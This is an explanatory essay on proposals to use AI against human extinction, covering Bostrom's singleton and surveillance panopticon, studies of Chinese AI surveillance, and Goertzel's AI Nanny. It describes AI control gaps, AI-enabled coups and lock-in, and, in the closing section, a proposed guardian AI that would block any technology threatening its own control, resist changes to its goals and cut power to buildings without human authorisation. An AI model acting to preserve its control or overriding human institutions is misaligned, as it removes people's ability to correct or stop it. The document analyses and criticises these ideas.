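# Using AI to steer civilisation away from extinction, and the problem of who controls it

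## What steering away from extinction would involve

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, and researchers now apply it to threats such as asteroid impacts, engineered diseases, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI). Steering means deliberately changing which technologies people develop or use, when they do so, and who may use them, to avoid such a catastrophe. States already do some of this by treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, prohibits them from developing or using biological weapons. Several writers have proposed handing part of the work to AI, with proposals ranging from modest ones, in which an AI system gives advice or checks that governments are keeping an agreement, to ambitious ones, in which it watches everybody or governs.

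### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An outcome can meet one half of the definition without meeting the other. *Existential risk*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, gives human extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as examples, and the second need not involve any deaths. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints. In extinction, no humans are left alive. In irreversible civilisational collapse, people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to restore a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity has lost all meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way of regaining it, though people may live in great material comfort.

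An extinction-level outcome leaves no humans, or too few to sustain themselves, and it is hard to bring about. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out in *Extinction of the human species* (2025) that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the very wide range of environments people inhabit, and outpace people's ability to learn about the threat and respond. They find that most familiar candidate causes, including nuclear war and natural pandemics, would probably not cause extinction on their own, though several together might. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg describe three layers of defence: prevention, response before the damage becomes global, and the resilience of survivors. Steering away from extinction mostly involves the first two.

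*Endgame Philosophy*, a critical essay on Bostrom's work, objects that his definition sets the threshold so high that planet-wide mass suffering falls into a lesser category as long as humanity eventually recovers. The definition is open to that complaint as a ranking of what matters morally. But a high threshold is an advantage when deciding who should have extraordinary powers, because an ordinary disaster should not be enough to justify them. The phrase about humanity's potential is the weaker part of the definition. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report the criticism that Bostrom's own picture of a desirable future owes much to transhumanism, the movement for using technology to surpass human limits, and that most people alive would probably not share it. An agency with a mandate to protect "potential" would have a lot of room to interpret its orders.

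### Where the danger starts

Natural threats are the best measured and look the smallest. Researchers cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to put the chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century. One critic cautions that early humans, unlike people today, did not depend on fragile supply chains. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind in the coming century at about one in six, more than a thousand times higher. Nearly all of the difference comes from human activity. Ord gives one in ten to AI that does not share human goals and one in thirty to engineered pandemics. These estimates deserve much less trust than the one for natural causes. Ord offers them as orders of magnitude, and critics have called several of them too high. Other specialists consider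 extinction by an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, though they do not rule it out.

Human-made dangers can arise from deliberate misuse, accidents or competition between states. Deliberate misuse requires someone who wants mass death. Such people are rare, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to weaponise anthrax and carried out nerve agent attacks. An accident requires only a mistaken belief that something is safe. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", organisms built from molecules of the opposite handedness to those of all existing life, because immune systems might fail to recognise them. Competition between states can produce a catastrophe that none of them wants. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very rapid technological progress would create, gives the example of a nuclear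 power about to perfect its missile defences. Its rivals may feel pressure to strike before the defences are complete.

AI can contribute to any of the three kinds of human-caused risk. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish misalignment, in which a system pursues objectives its designers did not intend, from harmful use by people, organisational failure and competitive deployment.

Different risks need different remedies. Preventing an asteroid impact doesn't require policing anyone. Stopping a cult that wants to cause extinction requires finding it among eight billion people, most of whom have done nothing to warrant attention. A laboratory that is merely careless will often accept help. Rival states may be unable to stop competing even when each can see what the other is doing.

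### Four jobs, and one pandemic

Steering consists of four jobs: detecting a danger, judging what to do about it, getting the parties to agree, and enforcing the decision. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) similarly sorts useful AI applications by whether they help people to identify challenges and strategies, to coordinate, or to carry the strategies out. Detection and judgement are listed separately here because they require different powers.

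Suppose a small group sets out to build a virus that spreads for weeks without symptoms and then kills. This is close to what biosecurity researchers call a "stealth" pandemic, in which most people are infected before anyone knows the pathogen exists.

Detection could happen at two points. Before the release, the group may need to order synthetic DNA, and software could compare such orders with known dangerous sequences. After the release, Forethought suggests, AI-assisted biosurveillance might detect transmission early enough to contain it. AI mainly makes it possible to check more material than human analysts could. Detection requires the authority to inspect manufacturers' order books and samples from patients or travellers. There will always be an argument for extending this authority, because the group will order from whichever company the scheme does not cover.

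If an unfamiliar genetic sequence turned up in samples from two cities, somebody would have to judge whether it was natural, an accident or an attack, and whether to close the airports. An AI system could forecast the spread under each assumption and compare the likely harm from waiting with that from acting. It would need only to advise, with no formal authority, but time pressure may give it more power in practice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites Robert F. Kennedy's remark that the American government would probably have taken a different and much riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis if it had been forced to settle it in twenty-four hours. Officials with an hour to decide may find that they have no grounds to overrule a system with a good record. But that record can't fully show how well the system forecasts extinction risks, because it can be tested on ordinary outbreaks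 but not on past human extinctions.

Governments would next have to reach agreements, which might require them to share samples promptly, make every supplier screen its orders, or give up a whole line of research. Forethought proposes automated negotiation tools that could search many possible bargains and keep each side's private information confidential. It also proposes AI arms inspectors that could be relied on not to leak what they learn. Such inspections would be a form of *structured transparency*, an arrangement that lets an inspector learn one agreed fact from data without seeing the rest. For example, an inspector could learn that a laboratory holds no forbidden pathogen without learning anything about its commercial work. All of this depends on the consent of states, which must let inspectors in and can later withdraw that consent.

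Enforcement requires the power to refuse an order, shut a laboratory, detain a group or quarantine a city, even if the people concerned or their government object. Part of this is *preventive policing*, which means stopping individuals or small groups before they carry out an act of mass destruction. AI could block suspicious orders automatically, and Forethought says that sufficiently robust systems might even enforce some provisions of a treaty themselves. To work against a pathogen, this coercive authority would also have to act fast and across borders, and no international body now has such power over laboratories everywhere.

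Some protective measures require no coercion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends germ-killing far-ultraviolet light in indoor spaces, stocks of protective equipment, and infrastructure for tracking new pathogens. Such measures limit the damage that an undetected conspirator can do, and so reduce how much policing anyone can reasonably demand. This is the appeal of *differential technological development*, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that protection arrives first. Forethought observes that a single organisation can often speed up a helpful tool, whereas delaying a harmful one more often takes a consensus. When AI is advancing quickly, speeding up a remedy by even a few months might make it arrive before the threat. The strength of this argument depends on whether builders can tell in advance which tools are protective,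 since software that designs vaccines may also help someone design a virus.

### One authority over the world

Agreement and enforcement are both hard because there is no authority above the states. Some writers conclude that there should be one. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

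The concept of a singleton is broader than world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom even allows for a moral code that everyone follows because its followers favour one another and penalise everyone else. All singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, but a singleton need not interfere in daily life, and it might contain societies as varied as today's. A world government with rivals, such as independent space colonies within reach of Earth, would not be a singleton.

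The case for a singleton is that an authority above all the participants in an arms race could end it. Such a race can ruin or kill them all even though each would prefer to stop, because none can rely on the others to stop too. Bostrom adds that a singleton set up in advance might prevent one state or clique from using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else, and might share the technology's benefits more fairly. The argument is more urgent if, as his later "vulnerable world" hypothesis assumes, some future invention may make mass destruction easy.

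Bostrom also gives the case against a singleton, which is at least as strong. When an ordinary state goes bad, its neighbours may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate or see from other countries that life could be different, and foreign inventions eventually reach it. A bad singleton would face none of these correctives. With good enough surveillance it could detect every challenge from within, and Bostrom thinks it might then be perpetually stable. That is very nearly the permanent global totalitarianism that the Alignment Forum entry counts as an existential risk in its own right. Even a well-meant founding charter could be a hazard. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the constitution of a global government, with no competitors and with AI to preserve it, might last for an extremely long time, including any mistakes in it.

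So the dispute is partly about probabilities. The more likely someone thinks it is that rival states will eventually destroy the world, the greater the risk of a bad singleton they will accept. Nobody has good estimates of either probability. An attempt by one country to impose a singleton on armed opponents could also start the war it was supposed to prevent. Bostrom nevertheless thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton.

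### The central dilemma

The difficulty arises even without a singleton, because a system powerful enough to stop anyone from causing human extinction may also be powerful enough to rule the world.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) describe a mild form of the problem of who controls AI used to prevent extinction. They define an *existential safety system* as a somewhat autonomous unit of people, automated tools or both, whose primary purpose is to protect global public safety at a scale relevant to existential risk. Their examples include a system that monitors manufacturing around the world for the capacity to build destructive technology, one that predicts conflicts between powerful entities, and one that issues shutdown commands to dangerous machines. Most of these would only warn human authorities, but Critch and Krueger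 think the potential for misuse would still create strong pressure for many countries to share in governing such a system. If the countries could not agree on terms, they add, the system might never be created. The world would then either go without the protection or forgo valuable activities that are unsafe without it.

The same tools can be used to protect people or to oppress them. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, better surveillance could find bioterrorists and people plotting a coup, but it could equally find dissidents for an authoritarian government. The paper also notes that dictators have so far needed human supporters, who can desert. Automated police and soldiers would not desert, so an enforcement system built to prevent extinction might also be used to carry out an AI-enabled coup or lock in a regime.

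The obvious answer is to share control. Critch and Krueger suggest a diverse committee, each of whose members could start a safe shutdown, so that no group could risk everyone's lives for its own agenda. They admit that committees diffuse responsibility and are prone to groupthink and collusion. Enforcement adds a further problem, because a member caught breaking the rules could shut the system down. Removing members' power to do so would again leave some of those the system governs without control over it.

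AI makes the dilemma worse because it is itself one of the dangers to be managed. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something equally bad from advanced AI. Many leading researchers think such an outcome highly unlikely. Sienicki and Sienicki express the underlying worry as a gap:

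G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI(t) stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, constrain and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is shorthand, and a widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate. An AI guardian adds to C_control(t) if it works, but it also adds to C_AI(t), because it is itself a very capable AI system with unusual access and powers.

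Proposals for steering with AI vary so much in ambition that a general verdict on them would be of little use. Four questions apply to every one of them:

1. Who holds the controls? The answer should cover who can alter the system's instructions, who can switch it off, and who inherits these powers from their present holders.
2. What do the operators watch? Orders for synthetic DNA are a narrow target. A search for anyone who might be planning a massacre has no natural boundary.
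3. What has anyone tested? A success at screening orders is evidence about screening orders. It says little about whether governments would act on the alarm, or whether the operators would stay honest for fifty years.
4. Can anyone undo a mistake? A false alarm that holds up a parcel costs a laboratory a week or so. A mistaken quarantine of a country costs far more, but it ends. An authority that can prevent every challenge to itself can also prevent its own correction.

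## Universal AI surveillance: Bostrom's high-tech panopticon

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom describes a system that would monitor everyone, all the time, to find people planning mass destruction. Each person would wear a camera, and AI software would interpret the footage as it arrived. He calls this a "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century plan for a prison in which an unseen guard could observe any inmate. The case for building anything like it depends on Bostrom's argument about inventions.

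### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea or invention. Most of those drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent anything. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

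Bostrom's main illustration is the atomic bomb. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. He imagines that anyone could instead release the same energy by passing a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept such a secret for long, since other scientists would have found it too. Governments could not have rid the world of glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who merely wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

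The *vulnerable world hypothesis* generalises from this example. It holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its *semi-anarchic default condition*. That condition has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
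- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, and no dependable way to solve coordination problems that touch on vital security interests.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states pursue money, power or status, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. With eight billion people alive, 15% is 1.2 billion deaths, far short of extinction. He sets the threshold there because even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. Someone who would accept it only to prevent extinction needs a stronger hypothesis, which Bostrom defines but does not pursue.

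He sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

| Type | How the danger arises | Bostrom's example | What might prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning people go ahead with it | A physics experiment turns the planet into "strange matter" | More caution, provided that later users are cautious too |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups gain an easy means of mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every state |
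| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to use their destructive power | An arms race in which whoever strikes first survives | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming of 15–20°C where scientists expect about 3°C | Global governance, with each state enforcing the rules at home |

The hidden-risk type has a historical basis. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and they were right. Scientists predicted that the American Castle Bravo test of 1954 would yield about six megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere.

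The panopticon mainly addresses Type 1 vulnerabilities. Body cameras would not prevent a mistaken calculation, and they would do little to stop a government from launching a first strike.

### Why Bostrom finds milder measures insufficient

Giving up technology altogether would require people everywhere to stop inventing things. Bostrom considers this unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself amount to an existential catastrophe. He thinks it makes more sense to give up particular lines of research. For instance, he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy would not make up for making bombs easier to build. Differential technological development can also delay the danger, but it is not a lasting solution if destruction remains easier than protection.

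Changing what people want could help against some dangers. Only a few governments could launch a nuclear first strike, and the danger would shrink greatly if they regarded one another as Finland and Sweden do. Changing motives would help less if mass destruction became easy, because the whole human population would have to lose the wish to destroy. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to destroy civilisation, would cut this risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows, to within several powers of ten, how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology. It might take hundreds, each destroying a city, or it might take one. If this uncertainty is spread evenly over three to six powers of ten, halving the number of destroyers lowers it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 10% of the narrower range and 5% of the wider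 one.

Ordinary selfishness is no easier to remove. Bostrom considers an act that saves each person who does it a small share of their income, but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took a saving of 2% rather than 1% to tempt half of them, they would avert disaster only if the saving was between 1% and 2%.

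Deterrence fails against Type 1 because some members of the apocalyptic residual would act even if they were certain to be caught and then punished or killed. Secrecy fails because other scientists can make the same discovery. Controls on materials can work for plutonium but not for common kitchen items. Bostrom concludes that a general solution requires closing two gaps in governance. States would need the power to stop any small group from carrying out a highly illegal act, and the world would need the power to make states cooperate.

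### How the panopticon would work

Bostrom offers the details as an illustration, and he chose the Orwellian names on purpose.

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and with cameras that point in several directions. People may take it off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles.
2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio. AI algorithms classify what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
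3. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The system blurs intimate body parts, and it can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them.
4. The officer may ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or may send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The police may arrest a wearer who ignores repeated warnings.
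5. Automated tools and human supervisors watch the officers to prevent abuse.

AI makes the scheme conceivable because it does nearly all of the watching, and human officers see only what the software passes on. The fifth step is the least developed because Bostrom gives it only one sentence. He doesn't say who would supervise the people who decide what counts as suspicious, although changing their criteria would change what the whole system flags.

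He also mentions looser versions. The software could send an anonymised clip to a hundred randomly chosen citizens and forward it to the authorities only if at least ten thought it worth investigating. Or a state could require tags only for people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern".

Bostrom says that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP. The $140 is a supposition, and he does not estimate what a tag, its data and its share of an officer's salary would cost. He also does not specify how he measures GDP, which affects whether the percentage is right. In 2019, monitoring about 7.7 billion people at that price would have cost about 1.2% of world output at market exchange rates, which was a little under $90 trillion. The cost would have been below 1% only at purchasing power parity, which adjusts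 for lower prices in poorer countries and put output above $130 trillion. Output at market rates has since passed $110 trillion, partly through inflation, so monitoring eight billion people would now cost $1.12 trillion a year, or roughly 1%. Market rates are the better guide to the price of imported cameras and chips, while purchasing power parity is the better guide to local officers' wages.

### Eight thousand plotters among eight billion people

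Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If the figure were exactly one in a million, a population of eight billion would include 8,000 plotters. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else. It finds 7,920 plotters, misses 80, and flags about eight million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for every plotter it finds. If it wrongly flags only 0.01%, it still flags about 800,000 innocent people, or roughly 100 for every plotter it finds.

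Bostrom discusses the second ratio. He thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He is predicting how frightened people would react, not recommending the policy. In the panopticon, an officer would check each flag before anyone made an arrest, so most of the 800,000 would be questioned rather than imprisoned.

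The calculation assumes that the software judges each person once, but it would judge everyone wearing a tag all day, every day. If the 0.1% error rate applied to each day separately, and each day's errors were independent, about 31% of innocent people would trigger at least one false alarm in a year. Even at 0.01% a day, the figure would be 3.6%, or nearly 290 million people. Reviewing the alarms would be affordable. The higher rate would produce eight million alarms a day, which about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could review at ten minutes each. But if each detected plotter set off one alarm a year, an officer would come across a plotter about once in 7,700 shifts, or roughly once in a career, which would make it hard to stay alert.

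Some people would also be wrongly flagged more often than others. Tech Policy Press' *Surveillance Tech Heightens Chilling Effects for Disabled Protestors* warns that software that looks for suspicious behaviour could flag disability-related movements or assistive devices. Airport scanners already flag some travellers' prosthetic limbs. Even if the average error rate is 0.1%, a few people may therefore face constant false alarms while most face almost none.

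The plotters whom the system misses pose the opposite problem. With home-made nuclear bombs, 80 missed plotters could mean 80 ruined cities. With a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, one would be enough. Suppose the whole system, officers and police included, stops 99.99% of attempts, and each of the 8,000 plotters tries once. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none succeeds is

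0.9999^8,000 ≈ 0.45

If 8,000 plotters each tried once, a system that missed one attempt in 10,000 would leave a 55% chance of catastrophe. If 8,000 new plotters tried every year, the chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe would be about 2%. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 8,000 attempts in a single year, the system could miss only about one in 800,000. Bostrom asks for "extremely high reliability", and for the worst technologies that means a failure rate far below one in 10,000.

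### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom concludes that his argument provides a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, preventive policing and global governance, meaning one that counts in their favour but that other reasons may outweigh. He takes its strength to be roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He gives no verdict on whether the world should build the panopticon, and he says almost nothing about the arguments against it because he considers them well known.

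His conditional claim is much bolder. He writes that civilisation would need real-time surveillance of everyone, everywhere, to have a general ability to cope with inventions that put mass destruction within anyone's reach. This is nearly true by definition, because a "black ball" is an invention that devastates civilisation by default. If cheap vaccines or protective masks could prevent the devastation, the invention would not be a black ball. The real dispute is over whether any such technology exists, and whether governments with these surveillance powers would use them to stop it.

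Bostrom also argues that waiting for proof of the danger may be a mistake. A laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might show how to misuse it. That would leave hours or days to respond, but a reliable panopticon would take years to build. One option is to build the system in advance and use very little of it until an emergency. Bostrom admits that this creates the means for "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes a warning that cameras in people's homes would be hard to remove and dangerous in the wrong hands, even if the authorities switched them on only with a warrant. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking biotechnology equipment and vetting laboratory staff.

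### Whether the danger is real

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of the argument in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see a data series for any of guns, germs, aircraft or computer hacking that showed small groups becoming steadily more destructive, as people in the technology world often claim. He cited the writer Kevin Kelly, who holds that one person working alone can kill no more people today than two thousand years ago, and Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons by lethality per dollar and found nuclear bombs roughly on a par with the AK-47. The heavier weapons also need large support teams.

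The record cannot refute Bostrom's hypothesis, because a single black ball would break the pattern. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, which supports his case. But the strength of his argument depends on how probable the hypothesis is, so the absence of a trend weakens it. Hanson adds that extreme cases make a poor basis for law. He thinks people should weigh the unlikely disasters that more governance would prevent against the unlikely disasters it would cause, and look just as hard for new dangers that governance would create.

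People who want to destroy civilisation may be much rarer than one in a million. If they were one in a billion, there would be eight of them, and a system that stopped 99.99% of attempts would have a 99.9% chance of stopping them all. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it would also flag 100,000 innocent people for every plotter, which would make watching everyone harder to justify than if plotters were more common.

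The surveillance might also affect their number. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group and pays little attention to what creates it. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of this group. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. In the earlier example, if the panopticon drove twice as many people to attempt mass murder, the chance of stopping all of them would fall from 45% to 20%. Ćirković's main illustration is fictional, so it shows how the effect could work but not how large it is.

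His alternative is to map the possible technologies and how they depend on one another, so that researchers can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He accepts that this would be hard but compares it to the work of a car mechanic, who can find a fault without knowing every part in detail. Bostrom already lists more risk assessment among his weaker measures, because an assessment reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. He also notes that such work can spread dangerous knowledge, and a good map of ways to destroy civilisation would help someone who wanted to do it.

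### Abuse and structured transparency

Bostrom concedes that universal surveillance could help despots resist rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it against people with unpopular beliefs. People who think everything they say is on the record may also become guarded and conventional. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, Schneier and Penney (2026) make this chilling effect their main objection and say it would suffocate the foundations of democratic society. They want bans on facial recognition, limits on tracking and keeping personal data, and the break-up of powerful alliances between states and technology companies. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raise the broader democratic objection that a small, unrepresentative group of scholars should not settle such trade-offs for humanity.

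Bostrom's reply is structured transparency. In his version, several independent parties must give permission before the system can operate, and a decision-maker receives only the information she legitimately needs, with names and other details removed where the purpose allows. Suppose the footage from the tags were encrypted and opening it required three keys, held by a judge, an opposition politician and an inspector from another country. An officer investigating a possible bomb might then see thirty seconds of a person's hands at a workbench, but would need a second permission to learn who the person was. A police chief who wanted a list of everyone at a political meeting would have to persuade all three keyholders.

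This would make abuse harder, but only if the keyholders stay independent. A government that could appoint or threaten all three would control the system again. The need for speed is also a problem, because keyholders who have to agree within minutes may approve everything, while a slow or hostile one could block the response to a real emergency. And restrictions on who sees the footage do not determine what the classifier looks for. Bostrom claims only that there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that is effective and "somewhat resistant" to misuse. He admits that flaws might appear only after a period of normal operation, and that even a sound system might inspire copies without the safeguards.

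Bostrom also replies that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a worse project begun in a panic. That is possible, but only if the first project is still run carefully during a panic.

### What AI surveillance has done in practice

The best evidence on what governments do with AI surveillance comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases of facial-recognition AI by local police and other security agencies, and compared these with records of 9,267 incidents of political unrest between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture (a large administrative district) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread in the data, security agencies there bought about 0.20 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter.

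Some other local change, such as an economic boom, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to deal with this problem. When protests break out elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm may affect whether one starts locally, but it should otherwise have little influence on what the police buy. Using only the variation in unrest that local weather could predict, they found a larger effect, about 0.38 standard deviations.

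They then tested whether the purchases reduced unrest by measuring how much weather favourable to protest increased unrest in each place. Directly comparing places with more and less AI would mislead, because agencies buy it where unrest is common. An extra standard deviation of previously purchased security AI weakened the effect of the weather by about a quarter. An equivalent increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras weakened it by about half, while cameras alone did not suppress later unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which suggests that the result does not merely reflect better-run local governments.

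The second finding is less certain than the first, because prefectures did not acquire their AI at random. The basic estimate of a quarter is also only marginally significant, though it becomes more significant with further controls. Beraja and colleagues caution that China's political stability does not rest mainly on AI. They did find that the purchases help the industry. Two years after a first security contract that followed local unrest, a firm had released about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, and firms with such contracts became about three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys surveillance to control protest therefore also pays for better surveillance products, some of which are exported.

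*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, reaches a similar result using a different method. The researchers used computer vision to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from 577,637 places in China, and linked them to 136,330 protests. Cities with more capacity for facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera density alone was not reliably associated with the total number of protests in a city. There were fewer protests within 200 metres of the most heavily monitored spots, with some signs that protesters had moved 200 to 400 metres away. These associations do not prove that facial recognition prevented the protests. The researchers' explanation is that cameras make people careful about where they gather, whereas facial recognition lets the authorities find organisers before a protest grows.

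Both studies suggest that a panopticon would get most of its power from identifying people, which is what structured transparency is supposed to restrict. Neither provides much evidence about stopping mass murder, because protests are public and involve many people, while someone building a weapon at home may leave few signs and has strong reasons to hide them. A technology that weakens the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest by a quarter or a half can be very useful to a government but far too unreliable to stop 8,000 determined killers.

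Democracies also have trouble keeping such tools within their rules. The Marshall Project (2025) describes a privately run camera network in New Orleans that used a phone app to tell police officers when and where it had detected someone on a wanted list. The city's chief public defender complained that the private arrangement removed the guardrails that normally apply to the police. Supporters said the network had contributed to a pronounced fall in crime. Shortly before the Washington Post published an investigation, the police department announced that it would suspend its use of the technology. This doubtful practice could be stopped because journalists could investigate it and the police cared about the result. But officers had already got round the city's limits on facial recognition while those limits were still in force.

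### Countries that refuse, and countries that fight

A panopticon that covered most countries would still leave gaps. If plotters were spread evenly, a country with 1% of the world's population would contain 80 of the 8,000, and others could move there. Bostrom accepts that for a pathogen able to kill billions, even one state without adequate controls would be unacceptable. He compares a country that refused such controls on constitutional privacy grounds to a failed state that shelters pirates. Other states would presumably have to persuade or compel it, which is why he thinks some dangers require strong global governance as well as policing.

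Surveillance at home could also make war between states more likely or more destructive. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars have depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds it equally plausible that it would do more harm than good without a reliable way to settle international disputes. He also considers the possibility that rulers might kill much of their own population to stay in power. Today this would usually provoke revolt and wreck the economy, but an AI police force and robot workers could remove both obstacles.

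Global governance would in turn bring the dangers of a bad singleton. The necessary power could also arise without an agreement. Bostrom writes that, for the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose protective measures on everyone else in an emergency.

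## A guardian AI for the world: Goertzel's AI Nanny

Bostrom's panopticon would use AI to watch people, but human officers would decide whom to question and arrest. An older proposal would give those decisions to the AI too. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building an AI system somewhat more intelligent than people and putting it in charge of the world for up to 200 years. He called it an AI Nanny because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves.

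The Nanny's main task would be to hold off the Singularity, futurists' name for a point at which machines improve themselves too fast for people to predict or control the results. Goertzel wants a Singularity eventually, but he thinks nobody knows how to make one turn out well, and that engineered organisms, nanotechnology or uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity before anybody finds out. His follow-up paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), allows for either a Nanny that delays the Singularity until people understand it better or one that prevents it for ever.

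### What the Nanny would do

The Nanny would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to handle a wide variety of problems at or above the human level. It would have access to surveillance systems online and in the physical world, a huge force of robots, and links to building controls, robot factories and self-driving cars. It would choose whichever actions it calculated would best serve an explicit set of goals. Goertzel's list includes:

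- a strong inhibition against changing its built-in goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence
- a duty to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of goods such as food, water and housing
- a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
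- a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance
- a duty to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals.

Goertzel offers this as a rough sketch. If a company started training an AI that could redesign itself, the Nanny could detect the project from the company's messages and electricity use, classify it as a threat and cut the power to the building without involving the police or a judge.

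"Mildly superhuman" understates how intelligent such a system would be. Goertzel imagines it as far above humans as humans are above apes, and apes cannot control what people do. Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk, objects in *First human upload as AI Nanny* that Goertzel's Nanny would still be superintelligent and hard to control.

Some of the goals could also defeat the purpose of the project. People are meant to use the 200 years to learn how to build a safe and far more intelligent AI, but experiments with such an AI might threaten the Nanny's control, and the Nanny would then have a duty to stop them. Under the handover goal, the successor is a more intelligent AI rather than a human institution, and it is not required to be benevolent. Although this goal is one of the simplest on the list, its timing is ambiguous. "Within 200 years" would allow an early handover, yet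 Goertzel accepts that if researchers solved the problem after 20 years, everyone would have to wait another 180.

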